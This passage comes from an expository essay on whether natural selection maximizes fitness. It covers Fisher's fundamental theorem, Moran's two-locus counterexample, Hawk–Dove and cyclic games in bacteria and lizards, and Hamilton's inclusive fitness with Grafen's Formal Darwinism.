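| Two asexual types with crowding | +0.167 | −0.167 | 0 |
| Sickle-cell, half of copies S | +0.079 | −0.011 | +0.068 |
| Sickle-cell, at equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sickle-cell, everyone AS | 0 | −0.225 | −0.225 |

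The partial change is never negative, while the total can be anything.

### What Fisher wanted

Frank argues that Fisher proved a theorem about a quantity nobody observes because he wanted a law of selection, and that he never meant to predict how populations change. Fisher's 1930 book begins, "Natural Selection is not Evolution." Fisher, who had some training in mathematical physics, compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics. A law like that holds for many kinds of system because it ignores most of their details. It can't predict exactly what a complicated system will do, just as knowing the force of gravity isn't enough to predict the path of a falling leaf.

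Fisher also argued that mean fitness should barely change. He treated fitness as a rate of population growth, which can't stay far from zero for long, so what he called the deterioration of the environment must usually cancel the gains from selection. Much of that deterioration comes from competitors that are improving too. Frank describes this balance as an approximate conservation law and says that most commentators have ignored it.

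This explains why Fisher disliked Wright's use of the theorem to calculate how fast populations climb. He complained that Wright's equation treated selection as governed by the average condition of a species, when it acts on individuals. He also doubted that the landscape made sense when many genes were involved. With two alleles at each of 1,000 loci, there are 3^1000 possible genotypes, far more than any species has individuals. One more copy of an allele may well create a genotype that has never existed before, so mean fitness needn't change smoothly when gene frequencies do. Wright conceded in 1964 that this was a practical difficulty for calculations with more than two or three pairs of interacting genes.

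Frank's account seems convincing as history, since it explains how Fisher could believe both that his theorem was exact and that mean fitness sometimes falls. On his account, the theorem gives no reason to expect mean fitness to rise.

### Is the partial change what selection does?

The theorem could still support a weaker claim, which Birch calls MAX-B, that selection always pushes mean fitness upwards even if other things push it down. This would be true if the partial change were the part of the total change that selection causes, but Birch thinks it isn't. In the sickle-cell example, nothing happens except selection and random mating. Selection makes S rarer, which changes the average effect of S. The −0.011 in the "environment" column is therefore also a consequence of selection, and leaving it out overstates how much selection raises mean fitness.

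Okasha suggests describing the partial change as the effect of selection in a constant environment, where the environment includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that if genes interact, selection can't act in a constant environment, because it changes the environment by changing gene frequencies. He concludes that the repaired principle is only a roundabout way of stating that mean fitness rises when genes don't interact. He is more sympathetic to Ewens's interpretation, on which the partial change is the part of the total change that one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

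Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, defends the theorem. He argues that if we accept its definitions of fitness and of "due to natural selection", we get a mathematical version of Darwin's claim that selection is an improving process, and we learn which quantity it improves. He adds that critics of Fisher's definition have offered no other way to isolate the effect of selection. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* similarly argues that selection can improve fitness even when other forces make the overall result worse.

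Grafen also revives a formula for the total change that Fisher published ten pages after the theorem:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

Here M is mean fitness, W is the additive genetic variance, D is the deterioration of the environment, and M/C is the effect of crowding. Grafen models a trait whose best value shifts steadily, as it might in a warming climate. The population ends up following the best value at a constant distance. His formulas imply that from then on selection keeps improving the population in Fisher's sense, but the shift in the best value exactly cancels the gain, so mean fitness stays at zero.

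The model also shows that Fisher's definition was incomplete. Selection raises mean fitness by removing individuals with extreme values of the trait, and Fisher's partial change leaves this out. Grafen accepts that the theorem therefore covers only directional selection, which shifts a trait's average. He notes that Sabin Lessard and Ewens, who replied in 2019 to an earlier version of his argument, remain unconvinced.

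The latest contribution suggests that the dispute may not have a solution. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives both the Price equation and Fisher's theorem from the rule for the change in a product,

Δ(bx) = bΔx + x′Δb

where x′ is the new value of x. In Fisher's theorem, x stands for gene frequencies and b for average effects. Economists use the same formula to study wage gaps. They split the difference in pay between two groups into a part that reflects different levels of education and a part that reflects different pay for the same education. They often care most about the difference in pay for the same education, because it may reveal discrimination, whereas Fisher cared about the part where b stays fixed. The algebra is the same in both cases, and the causal interpretation depends on what someone chooses to hold constant. Frank sees no resolution between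 people who find it misleading to isolate a force from its system and people who find it useful, and he recommends understanding both.

I would put the crux slightly differently.

Even on Grafen's definitions, selection improves fitness only as measured by the current average effects, and each step of selection changes those effects. Because each improvement is measured on a different scale, a series of them need not raise mean fitness.

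### Moran's counterexample

In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran showed that selection on two loci can lower mean fitness from one generation to the next, even when every genotype has a constant fitness. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists this result along with two others. Mean fitness doesn't depend on allele frequencies alone, and populations generally come to rest at points that aren't peaks or other flat places in mean fitness.

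As a simplified example, suppose each organism carries one copy of each of two genes, with allele A or a at one and B or b at the other. A works only with B, and a works only with b, so AB and ab have a fitness of 1 while Ab and aB die. Geneticists call this kind of interaction epistasis. The population starts with equal numbers of AB and ab, so every organism survives and mean fitness is 1.

If the organisms mate at random, half of the couples consist of one AB and one ab. With free recombination, each child of such a couple is equally likely to be AB, ab, Ab or aB, so half of these children have a fatal combination. They make up a quarter of all children, so mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.75 in one generation.

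Allele frequencies don't change. Half of the copies at the first locus are A before and after, and half of those at the second are B. The same point on Wright's map therefore has a height of 1 in one generation and 0.75 in the next, so there is no single surface for the population to climb. Fisher's theorem still holds exactly. The variance in fitness is zero at the start, so the partial change is also zero, and the whole loss of 0.25 counts as a change in the "environment".

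In this example, recombination arguably lowered mean fitness and selection did nothing, since everyone had the same fitness. But mean fitness can also fall while selection is making an allele more common. Suppose AB has a fitness of 1.5, ab still has a fitness of 1, and 10% of newborns are AB and the rest are ab. Mean fitness is then 1.05. Selection raises the share of A from 10% of newborns to 14% of adults, and Fisher's partial change is +0.021. But most AB adults mate with ab adults, and half of the children of these couples die, so mean fitness falls to 0.918 in the next generation.

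AB's share shrinks every generation until only ab is left. The population has lost its fittest type, and its mean fitness is 1, lower than at the start. If AB had started as more than one in seven newborns, it would have taken over instead, and mean fitness would have reached 1.5.

More realistic models can behave in similar ways. *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models* (Hastings, 1987) studies a trait that depends on two loci and has an intermediate optimum. The average trait moves steadily towards the optimum, but mean fitness doesn't change steadily.

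How far average fitness falls depends on how strongly the genes interact and how often they recombine. If Ab and aB had a fitness of 0.99 instead of 0, average fitness in the first example would fall by only 0.0025 in one generation. If the two loci were so close together that they never recombined, AB and ab would behave like two alleles at one locus and average fitness would not fall. *Maternal-Offspring Interactions* quotes the view that the old reading of Fisher's theorem holds exactly only under restricted conditions but is often a good approximation. This seems fair for weak selection with constant fitnesses, but the approximation can be much worse when fitness depends on what the rest of the population is doing.

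## What happens when the best trait keeps changing?

Biologists call fitness frequency-dependent when a trait's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. An aggressive animal may do well among timid neighbours and badly among other aggressive ones, so the advantage of aggression shrinks as it spreads. Skyrms notes in *Signals* that in such cases the fitness landscape may keep changing along with the makeup of the population.

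### The Hawk–Dove game

The standard example is the Hawk–Dove game, which grew out of 1973 work by John Maynard Smith and George Price (of the Price equation) on why animals of the same species so often fight with restraint. Pairs of animals meet at random and compete for a prize worth 2 units of fitness. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its fitness by 4 units. A Dove makes threats but retreats if its opponent attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, for an average of −1. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves average 1 each.

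If p is the share of Hawks, a Hawk averages 2 − 3p, a Dove averages 1 − p, and the mean payoff is 1 − 2p².

| Share of Hawks | Average for a Hawk | Average for a Dove | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 80% | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.28 |

Hawks do better than Doves when they are rare and worse when they are common, so the population settles at half and half. Everyone then averages a payoff of 0.5, compared with 1 if all were Doves. In a population that starts with a few Hawks among Doves, selection alone halves the mean payoff, without the recombination that contributes to the loss in Moran's example.

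The half-and-half mix is a Nash equilibrium, so no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Maynard Smith and Price wanted a stronger condition, because a mutant that does as well as the residents may still spread by chance. They called a strategy X evolutionarily stable if every alternative Y either does worse against X than X does, or does as well against X but worse against Y than X does. As *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory* points out, every such strategy belongs to a Nash equilibrium, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose foragers can search alone, which always yields 1, or jointly, which yields 2 if both partners do it and 1 otherwise. A population of lone searchers is at a Nash equilibrium because a single joint searcher gains nothing. But joint searchers do better when they meet each other, so lone searching isn't evolutionarily stable.

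The Hawk–Dove mix passes the test. If residents play Hawk half the time and a mutant plays Hawk with probability q, both average a payoff of 0.5 against residents. Against a mutant, a resident averages 1.5 − 2q and another mutant averages 1 − 2q². The resident's advantage is 2(q − ½)², which is positive unless q is one half.

Each animal at the equilibrium still maximizes its payoff given what the others do. Birch calls this "best-response maximization" and sees it as the main attraction of MAX-C, the claim that organisms have the best phenotypes available to them at equilibrium. In the Hawk–Dove mix this maximization is rather trivial, since every strategy averages 0.5. It is more substantial if an injury reduces the payoff by only 1. Two Hawks then average 0.5, so playing Hawk is better against both Hawks and Doves, and selection produces a population of Hawks. Each Hawk plays its strictly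 best strategy but gets half of what it would get if all were Doves.

### Why sons are as common as daughters

In 1930 Fisher used reasoning of this kind to explain why most species produce about as many males as females. Suppose that 20 adult males and 80 adult females have 200 children. Every child has one father and one mother, so males average 10 children and females 2.5. A son therefore gives his mother four times as many grandchildren as a daughter does, and alleles that lead parents to have more sons become more common. The advantage shrinks as the proportion of males rises and disappears when the sexes are equally numerous.

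A population with equal numbers of males and females can produce fewer young than one with more females. If one male can fertilize many females and the number of females limits births, 100 adults would produce 60% more young with 80 females than with 50. Maximizing mean fitness therefore doesn't explain why males are so common in species where a few of them father most of the young, but Fisher's argument does. Strictly, his argument is about how much parents invest in each sex. If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, the argument predicts half as many sons as daughters. It also assumes that sons compete for mates throughout the population, not mainly with their own brothers.

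### Which games have a hill to climb?

Selection raises mean payoff in partnership games, where both players in any encounter get the same payoff. Bratus and colleagues note that mean fitness in these games also rises as fast as possible, if the distance between populations is measured in a special way. Hawk–Dove isn't a partnership game, because a Hawk that meets a Dove takes everything.

But the Hawk–Dove game can be rewritten so that selection climbs a hill. Selection depends only on how strategies compare against the same opponents, so adding 1 to every payoff against a Hawk and subtracting 1 from every payoff against a Dove doesn't change the direction of evolution. Two Hawks now get 0 each, as do two Doves, and a Hawk and a Dove get 1 each when they meet. The mean of these adjusted payoffs is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. This mean, the height of the hill, is the share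 of contests between a Hawk and a Dove, not the animals' average success.

With three or more strategies, the trick works only if one can assign each strategy a score such that, whenever two strategies meet, the difference between their payoffs equals the difference between their scores. Rock-paper-scissors fails this condition because rock would need a higher score than scissors, scissors a higher score than paper, and paper a higher score than rock. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, mean payoff is zero for any mix of strategies. In the simplest model, the mix cycles forever while mean payoff stays at zero.

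If a win raises fitness more than a loss lowers it, the population spirals inwards to a resting point, and some quantity rises along the way. That quantity usually measures how close the population is to the resting point, so a biologist has to know the resting point before defining the quantity. Bratus and colleagues discuss a related example, the hypercycle, in which each of three types helps the next to reproduce. With rates of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, the population comes to rest at a mean fitness of about 0.098, although a different mix of the three types would have a mean fitness of 0.101.

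Sarkar argues in *Formal Darwinism* that under frequency dependence, selection typically does not maximize mean fitness, and that it is implausible that it maximizes any closely related quantity. Hawk–Dove seems to be an exception to the second claim, since selection there maximizes an adjusted payoff that is quite closely related to fitness. Cyclic games, in which the best trait keeps changing, support Sarkar's view.

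### Cycles in bacteria and lizards

In 2002 a team at Stanford and Yale tested cyclic competition with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain produces a toxin called colicin and is immune to it, a second is sensitive to it, and a third is resistant. The producer kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because resistance damages proteins that cells also use to take up nutrients. The resistant strain outgrows the producer, because carrying the toxin genes slows the producer's growth. In liquid, the resistant strain grew at 59% of the sensitive strain's rate and at 1.9 times the producer's rate.

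The team grew all three strains together for a week, about 66 generations, in three environments with three replicates each. In the first, shaken flasks kept the cells well mixed. In the second, the cells grew on solid plates, and every day the team pressed each plate onto sterile velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the velvet, which preserved the spatial pattern. The third was the same except that the team pressed the old plate down several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern. All three strains persisted on the undisturbed plates, where patches of each strain advanced into patches of the strain it outcompeted. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, the sensitive strain and the producer fell below detectable levels and the resistant strain took over.

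So mixing, which isn't a property of any strain, decided the outcome. In the flasks, selection also replaced the fastest-growing strain with a slower one. The producer had to kill the sensitive cells before the resistant cells could displace the producer.

A type can even harm itself by becoming better at beating its victim. If the toxin producer wipes out the sensitive strain quickly, nothing holds back the resistant strain. *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* cites the phrase "survival of the weakest" for this effect, which makes restrained types less prone to extinction, but adds that restraint can still lose when restrained and unrestrained versions of the same type compete directly. It is less certain that these cycles matter outside the laboratory. The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* reports that Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley found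 a similar pattern in the intestines of mice, but that others were not convinced.

The best-known cycle in the wild involves side-blotched lizards in California. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively studied males on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995. Hilbe (2025) reproduces their 1996 paper in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*. Males with orange throats are very aggressive and defend large territories. Males with blue throats defend smaller ones. Males with yellow throats look like receptive females and sneak into other males' territories. From 1991, Sinervo and Lively mapped the home ranges of 62 to 127 males a year and counted the females each male had to himself or shared.

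Blue was at a high frequency in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. The effects of neighbours fitted this order. In 1993, an orange male had exclusive access to 1.10 more females for each blue neighbour. In 1992, a yellow male gained exclusive access to 0.23 more females for each orange neighbour, plus shared access worth another 0.54. Blue males gained shared access worth 0.25 females for each yellow neighbour. The study was well designed, but its six years covered only one cycle.

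*Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) estimated how each colour did against each of the others from yearly changes in the same population up to 2013 and in three other outcrops, which researchers had stocked in 1999 with different mixes of colours. Yellow did best among orange males, blue among yellow and orange among blue, as before. But each colour did worst among its own kind, which pulls the population towards a mix of all three. With average temperatures and population density, the model settles within about eight years at roughly 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow alleles. However, hot summers and changes in density drastically shift the mix the population is heading towards from year to year, often to one in which a colour would disappear.

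These estimates assume that three alleles produce the three colours, which now seems to be wrong. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found only two variants near a gene called SPR. All 44 orange males had two copies of one variant, and 42 of 45 blue males had at least one copy of the other. Most yellow males were genetically like blue ones. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue variant turns yellow and sneaks if he can't get a territory. In simulations of 100 lizards over 1,000 generations, a three-allele model lost an allele in 91% of trials, compared with 3% for a two-allele model in which 40% of males with the blue variant became yellow.

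Some versions of the two-allele model cycle and others stabilize. The lizards are still good evidence for frequency dependence, but weaker evidence for endless cycling than they seemed in 1996. Their population may have a stable mix that the weather keeps disturbing.

### Splitting, extinction and reversal

Selection can also lead a population to the worst trait available. Suppose that birds compete for seeds, that x is a bird's beak size, and that x = 0 suits the most common seeds. The number of birds that the seeds can support is proportional to K(x) = e^(−x²/8), so it falls as beaks depart from that size. Birds with similar beaks compete most. A rare mutant with beak size y, in a population where everyone has size x, then grows at a rate of

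1 − e^(−(x − y)²/2) × K(x)/K(y)

If the residents have x = 1, a mutant with a beak of 0.5 has a rate of +0.20 and one with a beak of 1.5 has a rate of −0.03. Beaks therefore evolve towards 0. When they reach 0, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−3y²/8), which is zero for the residents and positive for every other beak size, because the residents are all competing for the same seeds.

Theorists call this evolutionary branching, because the population can then split into a small-beaked type and a large-beaked type. Birch notes that branching points are stable in one standard sense, since nearby populations evolve toward them, even though they are fitness minima, where nearby mutants can invade. The simple model leaves out sex. In a sexual population, matings between large-beaked and small-beaked birds keep producing medium beaks, so a split usually also requires birds to prefer mates like themselves.

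Selection can even drive a population extinct, which theorists call evolutionary suicide. In the Hawk–Dove game with an injury cost of 4, suppose that each animal leaves 0.7 surviving offspring plus half its payoff. A population of Doves grows by 20% per generation. Once selection has raised the share of Hawks to one half, the average animal leaves 0.95 offspring, and a population of 10,000 would shrink to a single animal in about 180 generations. Throughout the decline, every animal is playing a best response to the others. The example assumes that life doesn't get easier as numbers fall. In a real species, the decline might stop if smaller populations fought less or had more food.

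Selection can sometimes reverse because of an environmental change that the population did not cause. Most peppered moths in Britain were pale until the nineteenth century. Soot then darkened the trees where they rested, birds found pale moths more easily, and by the end of the century more than 95% of the moths around Manchester were dark. After clean-air laws in the 1950s, dark moths became rare again. As a rough illustration, if dark moths start at 1% and have a 10% advantage for 50 generations, they reach about 54%. If they then have an equal disadvantage for 50 generations, they return to 1%, even though selection raised mean fitness in the conditions of the time at every step.

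The moths are less of a problem for the idea of an objective than the Hawks and Doves are, because a biologist could say which colour was better in a given year without knowing how many moths had it.

### How far does the streetcar go?

The best defence of MAX-C against all this is Peter Hammerstein's comparison of evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before a final one. He proposed it for models with several loci, gene interactions and frequency dependence, the conditions that cause the most trouble for mean fitness.

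The Hawk–Dove game illustrates the argument. Suppose a quirk of inheritance holds a population at 30% Hawks, much as the sickle-cell allele stops at 20%. Hawks then average 1.1 and Doves 0.7, so any mutation that makes its carriers play Hawk more often can spread if it has no other harmful effects. When one arises, the population leaves this stop. Some mutation that changes how often its carriers play Hawk can spread at every frequency except 50% Hawks, where both strategies do equally well. More generally, the streetcar hasn't reached its last stop if a feasible phenotype would do better than the existing ones, so the last stop must be a Nash equilibrium. On this view, a branching point is only a temporary stop, because other phenotypes do better there.

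The theory describes where a population can stop changing for good, but doesn't guarantee that it will stop. The simplest rock-paper-scissors model has a Nash equilibrium with a third of each type, but a population that starts elsewhere circles it indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* similarly notes that definitions of evolutionary stability typically don't refer to the process by which strategies change.

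A population can also have more than one stable endpoint. If a joint searcher with an uncooperative partner got 0 instead of 1, lone searching and joint searching would both be evolutionarily stable. A population of lone searchers could then stay that way indefinitely, getting 1 each, even though they would get 2 each if they all searched jointly. Which endpoint a population reaches depends on where it starts, so even a complete list of Nash equilibria wouldn't identify a single quantity that evolution had maximized.

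Time is probably the most serious limit on optimization. Birch quotes Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, whose results predict optimal outcomes in the long run only if selection on the trait "remains invariant during the slow process of transitions between genetic equilibria". In a newly colonized habitat, they expect populations to be near short-term equilibria that later mutations could upset. Constant selection is easy to accept for a trait such as eye shape, because the physics of light has stayed the same for hundreds of millions of years. It is much harder to accept for the lizards' throat colours, whose resting point moves from one summer to the next.

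## Do organisms act as if maximizing inclusive fitness?

A higher termite worker spends its life rearing the queen's young and leaves none of its own, so it isn't maximizing its own number of offspring. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a broader quantity, inclusive fitness, which also counts what an individual does for the reproduction of its relatives. Inclusive fitness is the best candidate for a single objective because it covers social behaviour and reduces to ordinary fitness when individuals don't affect one another.

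### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Relatedness, r, is how much more likely than chance a social partner is to carry the same allele as the actor. Suppose each individual in a species has one copy of each gene, which is equally likely to come from either parent, and 10% of the population carries a certain allele. If an individual has the allele, there is a 50% chance that its full sibling inherited the same parent's copy. Otherwise, the sibling's copy comes from the other parent, who is no more likely than anyone else to have the allele. The sibling therefore has the allele with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. In general, this probability is r + (1 − r)p, where p is the allele's frequency, so r is ½ for full siblings. Full siblings also have an r of ½ in species with two copies of each gene, where r is ¼ for half-siblings and ⅛ for cousins.

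Relatedness (r) measures how much more genetically similar partners are than expected by chance. *Optimization of inclusive fitness* (Grafen, 2006) discusses a paradox that arises if relatedness means only shared ancestry. All living things descend from a common ancestor, so if we trace ancestry back far enough, every pair has a relatedness of 1. Measuring similarity against the current population avoids this, and allows r to be negative when partners are less alike than random pairs.

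Now suppose that siblings come in pairs and the allele makes its carriers help each other. Helping costs the helper c offspring and gives the sibling b more. Without any help, everyone has four offspring. The averages are

carriers: 4 − c + b × [r + (1 − r)p]

non-carriers: 4 + b × (1 − r)p

Subtracting the non-carriers' average number of offspring from the carriers' leaves rb − c, so the allele spreads if rb exceeds c, which is Hamilton's rule. The allele's frequency cancels out, so the condition is the same whether helpers are rare or common. With c = 1 and b = 3, and 10% of the population carrying the allele, carriers average 4.65 offspring and non-carriers 4.15. If b is only 1.5, the averages are 3.825 and 4.075, and helping dies out even though each act of help gives the recipient more offspring than the helper loses.

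The rule also covers harm. Suppose a chick that grabs food from its sibling gains 1 offspring and the sibling loses 1.5. An allele for grabbing has an advantage of 1 − ½ × 1.5 = 0.25, so it spreads. Once every chick grabs, each averages 3.5 offspring instead of 4. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, point out that Hamilton's claim that selection always raises average inclusive fitness must therefore concern a value attached to each allele, here 4.25 for grabbing and 4 for not grabbing, rather than actual offspring. The average of that value rises while the average number of offspring falls. They regard the rise as another partial change of the kind in Fisher's fundamental theorem.

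### Counting each offspring once

Hamilton calculated an individual's inclusive fitness by starting with its actual number of adult offspring. He "stripped" from this whatever was due to its social environment, then added its effects on its neighbours' offspring, each multiplied by relatedness.

The stripping prevents double counting. When b is 1.5 and c is 1, a carrier loses 1 offspring by helping. It also receives 0.75 more than a non-carrier does, because its sibling is more likely to be a helper. Its own help gives its sibling 1.5 offspring, which are worth 0.75 after weighting by relatedness. These add up to +0.5, which suggests that helping will spread, but the allele has a disadvantage of 0.25. The sum counts the same help twice, once for the sibling that gave it and once for the one that received it. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, trace this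 mistake to E. O. Wilson's textbook *Sociobiology* (1975). Grafen pointed out the mistake in 1982.

A biologist can get the right answer by crediting offspring either to the individuals that produce them or to the individuals whose behaviour caused them, but crediting both counts offspring twice. Grafen's derivation moves from the first method to the second. He begins with the Price equation, writes each individual's number of offspring as a sum of effects from everyone in the population, and regroups the effects under the individuals that caused them. The regrouping leaves a remainder, which he calls the Hamilton residual. Relatedness is the number that makes this remainder zero or negligible.

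Crediting fitness effects to the individual that causes them is more complicated, but Wild and West give a good reason to do it. They argue that selection can lead organisms to maximize a quantity only if each organism fully controls its own value of that quantity and selection favours genes that increase it. A bird, for example, controls how much it helps others but not how much help it receives. Inclusive fitness meets both conditions, at least in simple cases, so biologists can treat the individual as an agent that maximizes it.

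### Grafen's Formal Darwinism

Grafen's Formal Darwinism project tries to prove that it is legitimate to think of organisms as if they maximize inclusive fitness. It tries to do this by linking the Price equation to an optimization programme, in which an imagined decision-taker picks the feasible strategy with the highest expected inclusive fitness relative to the population's average fitness.

Grafen uses two definitions to connect changes in gene frequency to individual optimization. There is "no scope for selection" if no gene frequency is changing on average, and "no potential for selection" if no feasible alternative strategy would spread if an individual adopted it. He proves that if every individual solves the optimization programme, there is neither scope nor potential. If all individuals do equally well but could do better, there is potential but no scope. If some do better than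 others, there is scope, and each allele's expected change in frequency equals its covariance with inclusive fitness. He also argues the converse, that if there is neither scope nor potential, every individual must be behaving optimally.

The decision-taker can be quite sophisticated. In one of Grafen's examples, an animal gets a payoff of 0.9 if it hides and 1.05 if it eats, but if a predator is near, it is caught 20% of the time while eating, which reduces the average payoff to 0.84. Eating is therefore better unless the chance that a predator is near exceeds about 71%. Suppose that predators are near half of the time, and that the reeds rustle loudly half of the time. If a predator is near 80% of the time when the rustling is loud and 20% when it is quiet, the best strategy is to hide when it is loud and eat when it is quiet. This averages 0.954, against 0.945 for always eating. An animal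 that does this acts as if it had the right probabilities and updated them correctly, whether or not its brain does any such calculation.

The maximand also applies to the whole organism, not just to one trait. Grafen infers that the liver, kidneys, heart and brain should work together as if they had a common goal, because selection on each favours the same quantity. Models of a single locus can't show this. Grafen's inference is probably the best argument that selection on organisms has one objective.

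The proof needs several assumptions:

- Effects on an individual's number of offspring add up.
- The size of each effect depends only on the actor, which Grafen calls "actor's control".
- All individuals face the same set of problems, averaged over the circumstances they might encounter.
- The genes involved share a pattern of inheritance and the same relatednesses, which genes in one body don't always do.
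- Fitness isn't frequency-dependent.

The last assumption excludes the Hawks and Doves, so Sarkar's doubts about frequency dependence remain unanswered. Grafen acknowledges that this is an important limitation. Okasha and Paternotte doubt that the project can be extended to such games, because selection doesn't always lead a population to an evolutionarily stable strategy even when one exists.

### Do the links support the ecologists?

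Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, accept Grafen's proofs but deny that they justify ecologists' assumption that selection produces well-designed organisms. That outcome requires mutation to supply good designs and the genetic system to let the best one take over, but Grafen's links hold whether or not these conditions are met.

At the sickle-cell equilibrium, for example, neither allele is changing in frequency, but Grafen's theorem implies there is still scope for selection because some individuals do better than others. The theorem holds because "scope" includes hypothetical genes. An imagined allele that only AS individuals carried, and passed on in the normal way, would become more common. Okasha and Paternotte call this a "rather devious" way to link selection to optimality. The links would hold even if genetic obstacles were everywhere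 and organisms were badly designed.

Grafen could reply that such obstacles are exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte find it plausible that the success of behavioural ecology shows this, but then that success, rather than Grafen's proofs, would justify the assumption. They think the links are more useful as axioms, conditions that any definition of fitness should satisfy. One of the links alone determines the maximand up to an additive constant. On this view, Grafen has shown what the objective would have to be if there were one, but not that organisms achieve it.

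Lehmann and Rousset have a more technical objection to Grafen's test for potential, which switches one individual's strategy while everyone else's stays the same. A mutant allele that affects social behaviour will usually be in some of the carrier's relatives, who will also behave differently. They argue that a single switch captures only the direct effect on the actor and so doesn't indicate which way selection will go.

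### When effects don't add up

Additivity fails whenever the value of one animal's help depends on what the other does. Suppose that two siblings can each work on a nest. Helping costs 1 and gives the sibling 1, but if both help, each gets a bonus of 0.8. Without the bonus, helping could never spread between siblings, because ½ × 1 is less than 1. With it, a carrier's advantage over a non-carrier is

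½ × 1 − 1 + 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5p) = −0.1 + 0.4p

Helping now spreads only if more than a quarter of the population already carries the allele.

It isn't clear who should get credit for the bonus. If the sibling doesn't help, helping changes the actor's own score by −1 and the sibling's by +1, for an inclusive fitness effect of −0.5. If the sibling does help, the changes are −0.2 and +1.8, for an effect of +0.7. When helpers are rare, about half of a helper's siblings are helpers, so the average effect is +0.1, but the allele actually has a disadvantage of 0.1. This calculation overcounts the bonus because it credits all of it to each helper.

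One solution is to add a third term to Hamilton's rule for the bonus, as David Queller did in 1985. Another is to keep two terms and estimate b and c statistically, as the coefficients of the straight-line formula that best predicts reproductive success from the behaviour of both siblings. This regression version always gives the right sign, because the estimates absorb the bonus:

| Frequency of the helping allele | Estimated c | Estimated b | ½b − c |
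|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 0% | 0.73 | 1.27 | −0.10 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.40 | +0.10 |
| Nearly 100% | 0.47 | 1.53 | +0.30 |

The costs and benefits of helping are the same in every row, but b and c are different in each. To calculate b and c, a biologist needs to know the frequency and everyone's reproductive success, and someone who knows those already knows the direction of change.

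This is roughly what the public dispute over inclusive fitness has been about. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Wilson, whose views had changed a great deal since *Sociobiology*, criticized the theory in a *Nature* paper on the evolution of colonies with sterile workers. They argued that it depends on restrictive assumptions, including additivity. Some defenders replied that Hamilton's rule is "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself", and several more exchanges followed.

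Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, thinks the two sides were largely right about different things. Both accept that selection can favour helping relatives. The regression version of Hamilton's rule is general, but only because it resembles a tautology. Birch compares it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes, which is always true but doesn't predict who will win. The regression doesn't establish causes either. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) describe a "hanger-on" trait that makes its bearers seek out individuals of high fitness. The regression gives a positive benefit, *b*, even though no one has helped anyone.

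Birch still thinks the rule is useful for classifying explanations. If a trait spreads by selection even though it reduces its bearer's lifetime reproduction, there must be relatedness, and a biologist can then ask whether the relatedness comes from recognizing kin, staying close to home or something else. Splitting evolutionary change into effects within and between groups is a rival way to organize the same facts.

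Inclusive fitness is harder to defend as a property of an individual, because it does require additivity and actor's control. Birch's example is an alarm call that reveals the caller's position to predators. An animal that has called benefits less from the calls of others, so the value of a call depends on the recipient's behaviour as well as the caller's. Allen and Nowak concluded from problems like this that "there is no inclusive fitness at the level of the individual". Grafen conceded that additivity is not generally realistic and that nobody had settled how to define inclusive fitness without it.

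### A maximand that isn't fitness

Lehmann and Rousset find that something is still maximized when fitness effects aren't additive, but it has no obvious biological meaning.

Suppose that an animal sacrifices itself with probability z and otherwise reproduces, and that a sibling's tendency to sacrifice itself multiplies the number of offspring. The animal's expected number of offspring is then

(1 − own z) × (1 + 4 × sibling's z)

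A slightly more altruistic mutant can invade as long as z is below 1/6, and a slightly less altruistic one can invade when it is above 1/6. Following Lehmann and Rousset's method, one can construct a function of z that selection climbs in this case:

(1 − z) × √(1 + 4z)

This function peaks at z = 1/6, as required, but it is neither anyone's number of offspring nor a sum of offspring weighted by relatedness. The square root comes from the relatedness of ½, which appears as an exponent. The average number of offspring is 1.39 at z = 1/6, compared with 1.56 at z = 3/8.

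If the animal instead had 1 − (own z)² + 2 × (sibling's z) offspring, the maximand would be −z² + ½ × 2z, which peaks at z = ½. This is the benefit of helping times relatedness, minus the cost, as in Hamilton's verbal account. Lehmann and Rousset conclude that the maximand has a clear meaning only when effects are additive, as in this second model, and they think non-additive effects are the norm in social behaviour. The slope of every maximand they find is proportional to Hamilton's inclusive fitness effect, so they don't reject his rule. They think inclusive fitness correctly gives the direction of selection, but that comparing organisms to maximizing agents often adds little.

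### The dispute over folk inclusive fitness

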